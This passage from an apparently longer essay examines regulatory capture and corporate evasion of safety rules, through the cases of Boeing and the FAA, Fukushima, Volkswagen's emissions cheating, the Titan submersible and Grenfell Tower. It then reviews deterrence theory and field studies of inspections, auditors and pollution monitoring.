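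The FAA has begun to relax its controls too. Jalopnik's *Judge Allows DOJ To Drop Criminal Charges Against Boeing Over Fatal Crashes* reports that in September 2025 the agency let Boeing resume certifying its own finished MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks. The following month, the agency raised the 737 production limit imposed after the door-plug failure from 38 aircraft a month to 42.

### Fukushima

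On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The flood cut off the power that cooled the reactors, and three of them melted down.

In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the operator of the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. They based the figure on a government panel's view that a great earthquake could strike anywhere along the nearby part of the ocean trench. TEPCO's managers doubted that assumption, asked a civil engineering society to study it, and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO did not give the figure to the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, until 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

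The regulator had other warnings. At a meeting of its expert panel in June 2009, the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked why TEPCO's safety review had ignored a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in 869. The regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, let the review go ahead and left the tsunami question for later.

In July 2012 a commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima nuclear accident "manmade". It found that the regulator and the plant's operator, TEPCO, had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut all power, and that the regulator had not made TEPCO act. The commission described their relationship as a typical example of regulatory capture. That September, Japan replaced the regulator with one outside the industry ministry.

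It is less certain that a firmer regulator would have prevented the accident. In 2022 Japan's Supreme Court ruled that the state was not liable for damages, because a sea wall designed around the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the much larger wave that came. Critics of the ruling say TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight or moved backup generators uphill. Unlike a sea wall, these measures would not have depended on predicting the wave's height and direction correctly.

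### Was it capture?

In his classic paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A rule that favours a few companies may be worth millions to each of them, while it costs each member of the public very little. The companies therefore organise and lobby, and the public mostly doesn't. Stigler's examples included truck weight limits and occupational licences, which could keep out competitors.

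Safety regulators don't fit this account perfectly, since an airline crash is a disaster for the manufacturer too. Later writers put less weight on lobbying. In a 2014 essay on the financial crisis, the legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share an industry's assumptions because they admire its people, mix with them or see themselves as part of the same group. The political scientist Nolan McCarty argued in the same year that in complex fields, where expertise is scarce outside the industry, regulators have to rely on the companies they oversee. Barkett and colleagues similarly argue that after decades of mostly successful cooperation with Boeing, the FAA relied on trust in place of independent checks.

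Critics object that people often infer capture from a decision they dislike. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, proposed a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should say what the public interest required, and show that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. Carpenter had earlier shown that a regulator can favour large, established companies because it knows more about them, without being captured.

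The 787's lightning protection comes closest to passing this test. Boeing appealed, the FAA gave way within a week, and an employee complained about the influence of delivery schedules. But nobody has shown that the aircraft became unacceptably dangerous, so the case may not meet the first part of the test. The growth of delegation is even harder to attribute to Boeing, because it was partly public policy. Congress told the FAA in 2012 to work with industry on improving certification, and the FAA responded partly by expanding delegation.

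MCAS is a poor example of capture in Stigler's sense. In its charge, the Justice Department treated the FAA as the victim of a deception, and there would have been little need to deceive an agency that was willing to approve anything. McCarty's explanation fits better. The FAA was easy to mislead because it depended on Boeing to tell it which systems deserved attention. At Fukushima, a shared outlook is more plausible because the regulator was part of a ministry that promoted nuclear power, though the parliamentary commission reached its verdict after a catastrophe, when leniency was easiest to see.

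### The case for delegation

No regulator could easily do all of Boeing's compliance work itself. It would have to hire away from manufacturers hundreds of specialists whose knowledge would go out of date once they stopped designing aircraft. Delegation at least puts the decision near the people who understand the product. Aviation authorities in other countries delegate too.

Flying also became much safer under this arrangement. The FAA calculated in 2018 that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in twenty years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year and had one passenger death in total.

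This record is better evidence for delegation in general than for the version Boeing used. The FAA fully introduced that version only in 2009, and many aircraft flying in the following decade had older designs. Training, air traffic control and better engines also contributed to the record. The figures exclude both MAX crashes because they involved foreign airlines.

A regulator can use a company's experts without letting the company choose and supervise them. The FAA's older system partly did this. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors reported more honestly when factories no longer picked and paid them. US bank regulators keep their own examiners inside the largest banks, and some AI developers have recently given outside evaluators similar access. Under any of these arrangements, the FAA would have learned about MCAS only if someone with access to Boeing's test results also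 had a duty to report them.

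## How do companies get around safety rules?

Boeing made closer checks of MCAS less likely by describing it as an addition to an older system. Companies can get around safety rules in several other ways, some of them legal. Tax lawyers distinguish avoidance, which means arranging your affairs so that a rule applies less or not at all, from evasion, which means breaking the rule and hiding it. Companies can do either with safety rules, and may not know which they have done until a court or an inquiry decides.

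The maker of bus batteries from the earlier example, whose packs must pass a cold-charging test before sale, could try any of these:

| Method | May be lawful | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming the test | Keep the packs warm overnight, if the rule sets no starting temperature | Program the packs to recognise the test and charge more gently during it |
| Leaving the rule's scope | Sell only in countries that have no such rule | Claim an exemption for research prototypes while selling to ordinary bus operators |
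| Influencing the certifier | Choose the laboratory with the most lenient reputation | Hide failed tests from the laboratory |

### Gaming the test: Volkswagen

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and asthma attacks. For US approval, a new car has to pass a laboratory test in which it runs on rollers and follows a set pattern of speeds. The limit for Volkswagen's diesels was 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile.

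Emissions tests follow a fixed pattern, so software can recognise them. Volkswagen's software tracked the steering wheel, speed, running time and air pressure. A car that speeds up and slows down for twenty minutes while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly on test rollers. When the software detected a test, it switched the emission controls fully on, and in normal driving it cut them back. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

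Leaving the emissions controls on would have made Volkswagen's cars less attractive to buyers, because some models would have worn out their soot filters sooner and others would have needed more frequent refills of cleaning fluid. In its 2017 plea agreement, Volkswagen admitted that supervisors had realised they could not meet the new US emissions limit and still attract enough customers. In 2012, engineers suspected that some cars were breaking down because they stayed in test mode on the road. The company responded by making the software better at distinguishing tests from normal driving.

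Independent testers found the gap by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed near or below it. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that the high readings came from cars with each of the two clean-up technologies Volkswagen used, so a single faulty component was an unlikely explanation.

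The researchers didn't know what caused the gap. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. California's regulators tested updated cars and found that their emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted what it had done in September 2015, after regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

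The first violation notice covered about 482,000 US cars, according to Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing*. A second notice added models with larger engines, bringing the US total to almost 600,000. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. Steven Barrett and colleagues estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution from the first group of US cars would cause about 59 early deaths.

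In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to spend up to $14.7 billion on car buybacks or repairs, compensation for owners and clean-air projects. US courts sent an engineer and a manager to prison, and in 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers.

Other carmakers sold diesels that were much dirtier on the road than in the laboratory. In October 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation estimated that new European diesels emitted on average about seven times the limit in real driving. Many reduced their emission controls in cool weather, while the official test took place in a warm laboratory. European law allowed this where it was necessary to protect the engine, and manufacturers said that it was. In 2020 and 2022 the EU's Court of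 Justice read the exemption much more narrowly, ruling that manufacturers could not rely on it if the controls would be reduced for most of the year. Unlike Volkswagen, though, these manufacturers had for years been able to point to a clause that might have allowed what they did.

### Leaving the rule's scope: the Titan submersible

The Titan submersible carried paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down. OceanGate, an American company, built the Titan's hull from carbon fibre, although deep-diving submersibles normally use steel or titanium. The hull imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, OceanGate's chief executive Stockton Rush.

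The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) traces how OceanGate moved away from regulation over thirteen years. Under US law, a submersible carrying even one passenger for hire needs a certificate of inspection. Coast Guard policy limits certified passenger submersibles to 150 feet (46 metres), roughly as deep as emergency divers can go. A research vessel avoids most inspections if its owner obtains a letter of designation from the local Coast Guard office, but it may carry only crew and scientific personnel.

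OceanGate got such a letter in 2010 for its first submersible, the Antipodes, and called its customers "citizen scientists". They paid between $7,500 and $40,000 each. In 2012 the Coast Guard's Miami office refused to issue a letter because OceanGate was taking money to train passengers as pilots. The office later issued one that allowed only oceanography students. OceanGate went back to the San Francisco office, which had approved the Antipodes, but that office objected to a plan to carry investors. Rush later changed the customers' title to "mission specialists", a term borrowed from spaceflight, and the company began to route some of their payments through its non-profit foundation.

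Shipowners can also have a vessel "classed", which means that a private classification society checks its design and construction against technical standards. The three submersibles show how OceanGate's approach changed:

| Submersible | Working depth | Classed | Registered | Coast Guard status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodes | About 300 m | Originally, but OceanGate let it lapse | Washington State | Research letters from 2010 |
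| Cyclops 1 | 500 m | No | Washington State | No letter for its first three years, then one in 2018 |
| Titan | About 3,800 m | No | Nowhere | OceanGate never applied |

In 2017 an OceanGate employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush that the Titanic dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush planned to register the Titan in the Bahamas and dive in international waters, and that Rush said he would "buy a congressman" if the Coast Guard caused trouble. In 2019 the Bahamas told OceanGate that the Titan would have to be classed, and OceanGate dropped its application to register there. Its lawyer still told a US court in 2021 that the Titan was registered in the Bahamas. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* quotes a 2019 company blog post that said explaining every innovation to an outside body was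 "an anathema to rapid innovation".

Canada's transport ministry knew about the Titan, OceanGate's submersible, which sailed from Newfoundland. The ministry treated it as cargo because a Canadian ship carried or towed it, so nobody inspected it. Officials in the ministry's policy branch had learned in 2019 or 2020 that the people on board would be employees or paying passengers. Other government departments also dealt with OceanGate, but the safety board's chair said "no one was responsible for connecting the dots" (Baird Maritime, *Titan submersible had operated without oversight, Canadian investigators say*).

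Little of OceanGate's avoidance of safety rules was lawful. The US Coast Guard concluded that anyone who paid for a dive was a passenger for hire, whatever OceanGate called them, and that an American-owned craft was subject to US law even if it was unregistered. Its investigators would have recommended enforcement action for operating without a certificate, among other violations, but OceanGate had closed and Rush was dead. The rules did have some gaps, though. The international guidelines for passenger submersibles are voluntary, and no international body inspects craft on the high seas. The US National Transportation Safety Board blamed the rules more than the Coast Guard did. 6abc's *NTSB's final report on implosion of Titan submersible headed to Titanic wreckage* quotes the board's finding that the regulations for small passenger vessels "enabled" OceanGate to operate unsafely.

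The 150-foot limit may have made matters worse. Submersible companies told the Coast Guard's investigators that it discouraged new passenger services and might push operators towards breaking the rules. No submersible, however good, could have obtained an ordinary US passenger certificate for tourist dives to the Titanic. That doesn't excuse OceanGate, which also refused the independent checks that were available.

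### The inspection report and the complaint

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, inspected the first Titan hull and its equipment before the company began crewed trials. In a report he submitted on 18 January 2018, he listed 26 items that needed correction or further attention, and said nobody should use the submersible in trials until OceanGate had dealt with them. The next day, in a two-hour meeting that Rush recorded, Lochridge argued for more testing of the hull. OceanGate fired him on 23 January and wrote in the dismissal letter that he and Rush were "at an impasse" over the hull.

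On 6 February Lochridge complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. The Seaman's Protection Act bans retaliation against maritime workers who report safety problems. An OSHA investigator e-mailed the Coast Guard about the case, but the message never arrived. In June OceanGate sued Lochridge, alleging among other things that he had given OSHA confidential information. The investigator saw the lawsuit as a "big red flag" but had a large backlog and never began the investigation. Lochridge withdrew the complaint in December 2018 because of the strain of the legal battle and the lack of progress.

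The U.S. Coast Guard called this a missed opportunity, because early intervention might have made OceanGate comply or give up its Titanic plans. That is plausible but uncertain. Lochridge had inspected the first hull, which OceanGate replaced after a large crack appeared in 2019, so his inspection could not have found the flaws in the hull that imploded. He also didn't contact the Coast Guard directly. But OceanGate tested the second hull poorly too, making only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before taking customers to the Titanic in it.

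Another employee's objection stopped an expedition. In spring 2019, the director of engineering refused to approve the first hull for dives to the Titanic. This led Rush to schedule more test dives, and a pilot then found the crack during an inspection. Rush fired the director that July. When a later director of engineering left in early 2023, Rush kept the post empty for that year's dives.

### Influencing the certifier: Grenfell Tower

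On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. A refurbishment completed the year before had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. Most of the insulation behind the panels was combustible foam. BBC News' *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reported that the public inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" by the manufacturers.

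British builders and architects relied heavily on certificates and test reports when choosing materials. While the FAA had let Boeing's own staff check compliance, these documents came from bodies separate from the manufacturers. But the manufacturers chose and paid those bodies, and supplied much of their information.

Arconic, which made the panels used on Grenfell Tower, sold them in a flat form that builders riveted to the wall and in a folded form, called a cassette, that hung from rails. Grenfell had cassettes, which had burned far worse in tests in France in 2004. In 2008 the British Board of Agrément, a private certifier, issued a certificate that did not distinguish between the two forms, because Arconic had not given it the cassette results. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, concluded that Arconic had deliberately concealed the danger from 2005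 until after the fire. Arconic rejects this. In Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report*, its subsidiary states that it "did not conceal information from or mislead any certification body", and that the panels were legal to sell in Britain and more than thirty other countries.

Celotex made most of the insulation on Grenfell Tower. To sell it for buildings taller than 18 metres, the company needed a wall containing the insulation to pass a large-scale fire test. The wall failed the first test, in February 2014. For the second, in May, Celotex added fire-resistant boards where they would most help the wall pass. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, the Building Research Establishment, the former government laboratory that ran the test, was complicit. The laboratory's report left out the boards, so a builder who read it would have thought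 the wall had passed without them.

A third manufacturer, Kingspan, supplied a small part of the insulation. For years it relied on a successful test from 2005, although it had changed the product's formula in 2006 and later tests had gone badly.

The inquiry blamed much of Arconic's and Kingspan's success on the Board of Agrément's incompetence and its willingness to accommodate its customers. A certifier that depends on manufacturers' fees has a reason not to press them for unfavourable test results, even if nobody asks it to lie. The more honest reports in the Indian trial of pollution auditors suggest that this incentive matters. But even a fully independent certifier could have missed the cassette tests if Arconic had withheld them.

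Government experts and outsiders had warned about combustible cladding for years before the Grenfell Tower fire. After a fatal fire in Scotland in 1999, a parliamentary committee recommended that cladding should be non-combustible unless it had passed a full-scale test. In 2001 the responsible department commissioned such tests, and panels with a polyethylene core burned violently. The department did not publish the results or tighten its guidance. Six people died in a fire at Lakanal House, another London tower block, in 2009, and in 2013 the coroner asked the department to review the guidance. It had not finished the review when Grenfell burned.

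The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that the department knew the risks well by 2016. Ministers wanted fewer regulations, and this policy was so dominant that officials delayed or disregarded even matters of life and death. The official guidance was also seriously flawed because it accepted panels that met a standard called Class 0, which depended mainly on how the surface behaved in small-scale tests. Panels with aluminium surfaces could meet it even if their cores were highly combustible. This makes Arconic's claim that the panels were legal more plausible, but it doesn't answer the charge that the company withheld its test results.

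### Creative compliance and decoupling

Doreen McBarnet, a sociologist of law, studied tax and company accounts and developed the idea of creative compliance, which means meeting a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. She used the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 to show how it differs from fraud. Under US accounting practice at the time, a company could keep a partnership's debts out of its own accounts if, among other conditions, independent investors supplied at least 3% of the partnership's capital. Enron built partnerships around that figure. Where the 3% was genuine, this was creative compliance. In a partnership called Chewco, Enron's side backed part of the supposedly independent money, so the partnership did not meet even the rule's wording. McBarnet argued in a 2006 article that prosecuting the frauds would do nothing about the part of the problem that was legal.

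A company that practises creative compliance expects to defend its scheme openly, often with a lawyer's written opinion. One way to sort the cases is therefore by whether the scheme would still have worked if the regulator had known everything. European carmakers defended their cool-weather settings in court. Volkswagen's software worked only while regulators didn't know about it. OceanGate's job titles did badly when officials looked closely, drawing objections from Miami and San Francisco.

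A company can also adopt a good rule and ignore it. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because investors, regulators and the public expect them. These policies bring legitimacy but can get in the way of daily work if followed. Organisations therefore "decouple" policy from practice, keeping the policy on paper while staff work differently, and avoid inspections that would expose the difference. Meyer and Rowan did not think this was always cynical, since staff and outsiders often assume in good faith that everyone is following the policy.

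OceanGate's safety manual, for example, had 155 pages, of which four covered the safety of dives. It called for a director of safety, but the U.S. Coast Guard could not identify anyone who held the job. Under the company's risk system, significant safety problems counted as "strikes", and three strikes were supposed to cancel a dive. Investigators found no dive that OceanGate had cancelled this way, and no consistent record of strikes. The manual also encouraged employees to raise concerns, but Rush and other managers dismissed people who did.

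Meyer and Rowan's paper was mainly theoretical, but later research supports part of it. James Westphal and Edward Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, studied companies that announced they would buy back their own shares, which investors usually welcome. Some never did, and this was more common where the chief executive had more power over the board. The study was about finance rather than safety, but its finding fits OceanGate, whose board did little to restrain Rush.

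Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell (2012) describe a second kind of decoupling, in which an organisation follows its policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose. For example, a builder could have checked every certificate for a tower like Grenfell and still put up dangerous panels.

### Detailed rules or broad principles?

A speed limit of 65 miles per hour is a detailed rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a principle. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a detailed rule takes more work to write, because someone has to settle its content in advance, but a principle is harder to apply, because drivers must guess what a court will consider reasonable. He concluded that detail is worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often. On that reasoning, exhaust limits for millions of similar cars should be precise, while a one-off carbon-fibre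 submersible may have to be judged against a principle.

Detailed rules can make loopholes easier to find because companies can see exactly where the rules stop applying. After Grenfell, the government banned combustible materials in the outer walls of new residential buildings in England that were at least 18 metres tall. The ban is much harder to misread than the old guidance, but it didn't cover buildings slightly under 18 metres, whose residents may be no safer. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry similarly criticised a later law's definition of "higher-risk" buildings, calling a definition based only on height essentially arbitrary.

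When Grenfell Tower burned, England's building regulations already included the broad principle that outer walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire". In 2019 the inquiry's first report found that the tower's walls had not done so. The principle was sound, but "adequately" was vague, so architects and builders relied on the detailed guidance and its Class 0 standard. McBarnet saw a similar pattern in finance, where companies ask the regulator what a principle means and the answers gradually become a new set of detailed rules.

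Some evidence suggests that vaguer rules make people more careful. Christopher Agoglia, Timothy Doupnik and George Tsakumis (2011) asked experienced finance executives to decide how a company should report a lease. Those working under the less precise accounting standard were less likely to choose the treatment that flattered the company's accounts. But this was a hypothetical choice about accounting, and the executives could expect auditors and regulators to question a flattering treatment. A company with no inspector, like OceanGate, might treat a vague rule as permission.

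US emissions law combined the two approaches. It set a numerical limit and a laboratory test, but it also banned "defeat devices", broadly, anything that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with a few exceptions. Without that ban, Volkswagen could have argued that its cars had passed the only test the law required. Europe had a similar ban with an exception for protecting the engine, and the years of argument over cool-weather settings were about how far that exception went. A broad ban therefore closes many loopholes, but its exceptions need careful drafting, and someone has to test cars on the road to check whether manufacturers obey it.

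Principles also depend on officials who can apply them consistently. The U.S. Coast Guard's local offices had wide discretion over research vessels but little expertise in submersibles and no clear national guidance. They reached different conclusions about OceanGate, which moved its operations between their districts. The Coast Guard's investigators recommended removing most of this discretion by no longer designating submersibles as research vessels, and by making those that carry scientists meet the same inspection requirements as those that carry tourists. There are similar disputes over which developers and models an AI law covers.

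## When does enforcement change what companies do?

OceanGate took passengers to the Titanic without the certificate it needed, and no regulator stopped it. Volkswagen kept to the emission limit only when its cars were on test rollers. Both companies behaved roughly as economists would expect of a company that faces little risk of punishment. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treated breaking the law as a choice like any other, in which people weigh what they would gain against the chance and size of the punishment. A company that cares only about money will then follow a rule if

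p × F > G

where p is the probability that it is caught and punished, F is the penalty, and G is what it would gain by breaking the rule. The left-hand side is the expected penalty.

### Why a bigger fine is not always the answer

The battery maker from the earlier examples skips its cold-charging test because a 10% chance of a €1 million fine costs it less on average than a €600,000 delay. The regulator could reverse this by raising the chance of punishment above 60% or the fine above €6 million. Raising the fine looks like the better choice, because more inspections mean more salaries, while writing a larger fine into law costs almost nothing. Becker pointed out that if offenders cared only about the chance of punishment multiplied by the fine (p × F), a government could save money by catching very few of them and punishing those severely.

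Large fines have several problems in practice. A company can't pay more than it owns, and OceanGate had closed before anyone could fine it. Judges may hesitate to impose an enormous fine for one skipped test, so raising F can lower p. George Stigler argued that if small offences are punished as severely as large ones, an offender has no reason to stop at a small one.

Many laws also cap the fine. If the cap is €1 million, the regulator can deter small gains with few inspections, but no number of inspections will deter a large one:

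| Gain from breaking the rule | Fine needed if the chance of punishment is 10% | Chance of punishment needed if the fine is capped at €1 million |
|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | €500,000 | 5% |
| €600,000 | €6 million | 60% |
| €20 million | €200 million | Impossible |

Some AI laws cap fines at a percentage of turnover, so the maximum fine grows with the company. That fine still fails as a deterrent when one decision is worth more to the company.

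The chance of punishment is usually smaller than it looks because several things have to happen in turn. If an inspector has a 50% chance of visiting a factory, a 40% chance of noticing a skipped test, and a 50% chance of getting a fine through the agency and the courts, then the chance of a fine is 10%, and visiting every factory would raise it only to 20%.

Managers also act on their own estimate of the chance of being caught, which may be wrong. Volkswagen's US fines and settlements came to as much as $19 billion for nearly 600,000 cars, or more than $30,000 per car. Even a 10% chance of paying that would have meant an expected penalty of about $3,000 per car, probably more than the company earned on most of them. The people who approved the emissions-cheating software either thought discovery was very unlikely or didn't compare the expected penalty with the profit. They may also have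 expected to be in other jobs by the time anyone found out.

### Why many companies comply anyway

Inspections are so rare that one would expect far more companies to break the rules than seem to. OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency, and its state counterparts inspected less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they regulated in 2016 (Johnson, 2017, *Three Essays on Nonwage Compensation*). At that rate, the average workplace would be inspected less than once a century. The economist Winston Harrington described the same puzzle in American pollution control in 1988. Inspections were infrequent and fines rare, yet most factories appeared to comply most of the time.

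Harrington's explanation still assumes that companies are selfish, but it gives the regulator a better strategy. The regulator puts any company it catches on a watch list and inspects it often until it has behaved well for some time. A company that is caught then faces years of close attention as well as the fine, so a small fine can deter more than it would alone.

Companies may also comply for reasons other than fines. An accident can bring lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and lost customers, whether or not an inspector ever visits. Some managers think they ought to obey the law, or don't want to injure anyone. Some rules also cost little to follow. Reported compliance can also be false, in which case there is less compliance to explain.

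### Honest auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions three times a year and report to the state regulator. The factories chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees per audit. Taking the measurements properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all of them.

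Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help, randomly placing about half of 473 factories in it for two years. The researchers assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

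Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of factories as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% were in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed a factory as compliant.

The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly on the factories in the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better people. Duflo and colleagues can't say which part of the new system mattered most. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped.

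Emissions fell too, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The way the regulator penalised factories explains this fairly well. When its own inspectors found a factory at up to 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities less than 10% of the time. It did so more than 70% of the time when they found a factory above ten times the limit. Honest reports therefore raised the expected penalty mainly for the worst polluters.

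The size of the effect is less certain than its direction, because part of the effect comes from a few factories with extreme readings in the comparison group. When the researchers limited the influence of those readings, the estimate dropped to between 0.11 and 0.14. They also warn that the results might weaken over time if the engineers repeating the measurements began to collude with the auditors.

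More frequent inspections had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a companion experiment in which the Gujarat regulator more than doubled its inspections of randomly chosen factories. It cited them for more violations, but it didn't find more extreme polluters or impose more of the costly penalties, and emissions didn't fall significantly. The regulator apparently already knew where to look for the worst offenders, so the extra visits went mostly to factories it wasn't going to punish severely.

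Assigning the people who measure pollution doesn't guarantee their independence either. China assigns private firms to run its cities' air-monitoring stations. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 paper, found that some cities also signed contracts with their assigned firm, and that air pollution dropped around the time of signing. In Gujarat, by contrast, the central fund removed the most obvious way for a factory to reward a lenient auditor.

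### Do inspections prevent injuries?

Inspectors often visit a workplace because someone has just been hurt there. Injuries there would probably have fallen anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison overstates the effect of the inspection. California's safety agency avoided this problem from 1996 to 2006 by choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, described to Congress what happened at 409 of them. Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson had paired each one with a similar uninspected company in the same industry and region.

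The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries than the others, and their injury costs were 26% lower. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, or closed more often. They counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make companies keep better injury logs, which can make injuries appear to rise after an inspection even when they have fallen.

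However, the researchers had to find matching companies for the comparison group themselves, rather than having them chosen by lottery, because they knew which companies the state had picked but not the full list it had picked from. For this reason, the Department of Labor rated the study's evidence as moderate in its review.

Between 2001 and 2010, a federal programme run by OSHA randomly chose which of the most injury-prone workplaces on its list to inspect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) found that an inspection led to 9% fewer serious injuries over the next five years. Arnold Ventures, which funded the work, reports that the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance covered 13,251 workplaces and found a smaller reduction of 4% over about four years. If inspections had no effect, there would be a 7% probability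 of seeing a difference at least that large by chance. The 4% estimate deserves more weight because the researchers couldn't adjust the analysis after seeing the data, but it may be too low, since inspectors later visited 24% of the workplaces that had not been chosen.

Even the smaller effect, 0.8 fewer serious injuries per inspection, looks worthwhile. At the $44,000 per injury that the researchers used elsewhere, each inspection saved about $35,000 and cost OSHA about $3,400. The cost figure excludes what companies spent on safer equipment. Johnson and colleagues also estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces differently, and nearly that many by simply inspecting those where it expected the most injuries.

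None of these studies measured whether the *threat* of an inspection makes other companies more careful, so they may miss much of what inspectors achieve.

### When companies know who is measuring

Many American air monitors don't run every day. They collect particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. In the early 1990s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the cost at about $41,000 a year for a site that sampled daily and $21,000 for one that sampled every sixth day. The EPA published the sampling dates a year ahead, so polluters could tell when to limit their emissions.

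In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to compare air quality on sampling days and other days around monitors that sample once every six days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on sampling days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county had recently come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when its air had recently been good. It also disappeared after a monitor closed. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain unless emissions were deliberately cut on sampling days.

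Local officials, as well as factories, may have acted to lower the readings, because a county that breaks the limit faces stricter permits and can lose federal money for roads. Zou found that cities were 10% more likely to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

The government's own follow-up, the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), covered 2014 to 2020 and was inconclusive about monitors that ran every sixth day. Near monitors that ran every third day, pollution was about 9% higher when they were off. It was also about 4% higher when daily monitors were off, which might mean that some local agencies schedule maintenance for high-pollution days. The inspectors found no proof of cheating at any particular site, but they described a Texas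 case in which the state gave a company readings from a nearby monitor every five minutes, and the company allegedly used them to adjust its emissions. The EPA has since agreed to restrict who sees the monitoring schedule.

A different remedy is to penalise missing data. In an interview with Resources, an environmental-policy magazine, Zou gave the example of the EPA's programme for sulphur emissions from power plants. If a plant fails to report enough readings, the EPA fills the gaps with the highest recent value. This puts the burden of proof on the plant, and plants report nearly all their data.

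Continuous monitoring doesn't help if the company controls the instrument. In July 2014 China tightened its limit on sulphur dioxide from existing coal plants from 400 to 200 milligrams per cubic metre in most areas, and to 50 in crowded and heavily polluted regions. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from plants' own chimney monitors with satellite readings of the air around them.

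| Where the plant was | New limit (mg/m³) | Change reported by the plant | Change seen by satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most areas | 200 | −28% | −19% |
| Most polluted regions | 50 | −40% | None |

(The paper gives the plants' reported falls as 32.5% and 51%, but these are differences in logarithms, which overstate large percentage changes.)

Plants seem to have cut their emissions where the new limit was achievable, but at least some of them probably falsified their data instead where it was very strict. They had a financial reason to do so, because the penalty for false data had historically been lower than the penalty for exceeding the limit. Karplus and colleagues can't rule out that plants moved production to boilers without monitors. The comparison also needed plants with few others nearby, and judging by the number of monthly observations, only seven or eight of those were in the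 strictest regions. Plants in those regions openly reported exceeding the new limit about half the time at first, so not all of them were hiding violations.

### Publicity as a penalty

From 2009, OSHA sent a press release to local newspapers and trade publications when it fined a workplace more than about $40,000. Workplaces fined slightly less got no press release, although their violations were probably similar. Johnson (2020) used this cutoff in *Regulation by Shaming* to estimate the effect of the publicity itself.

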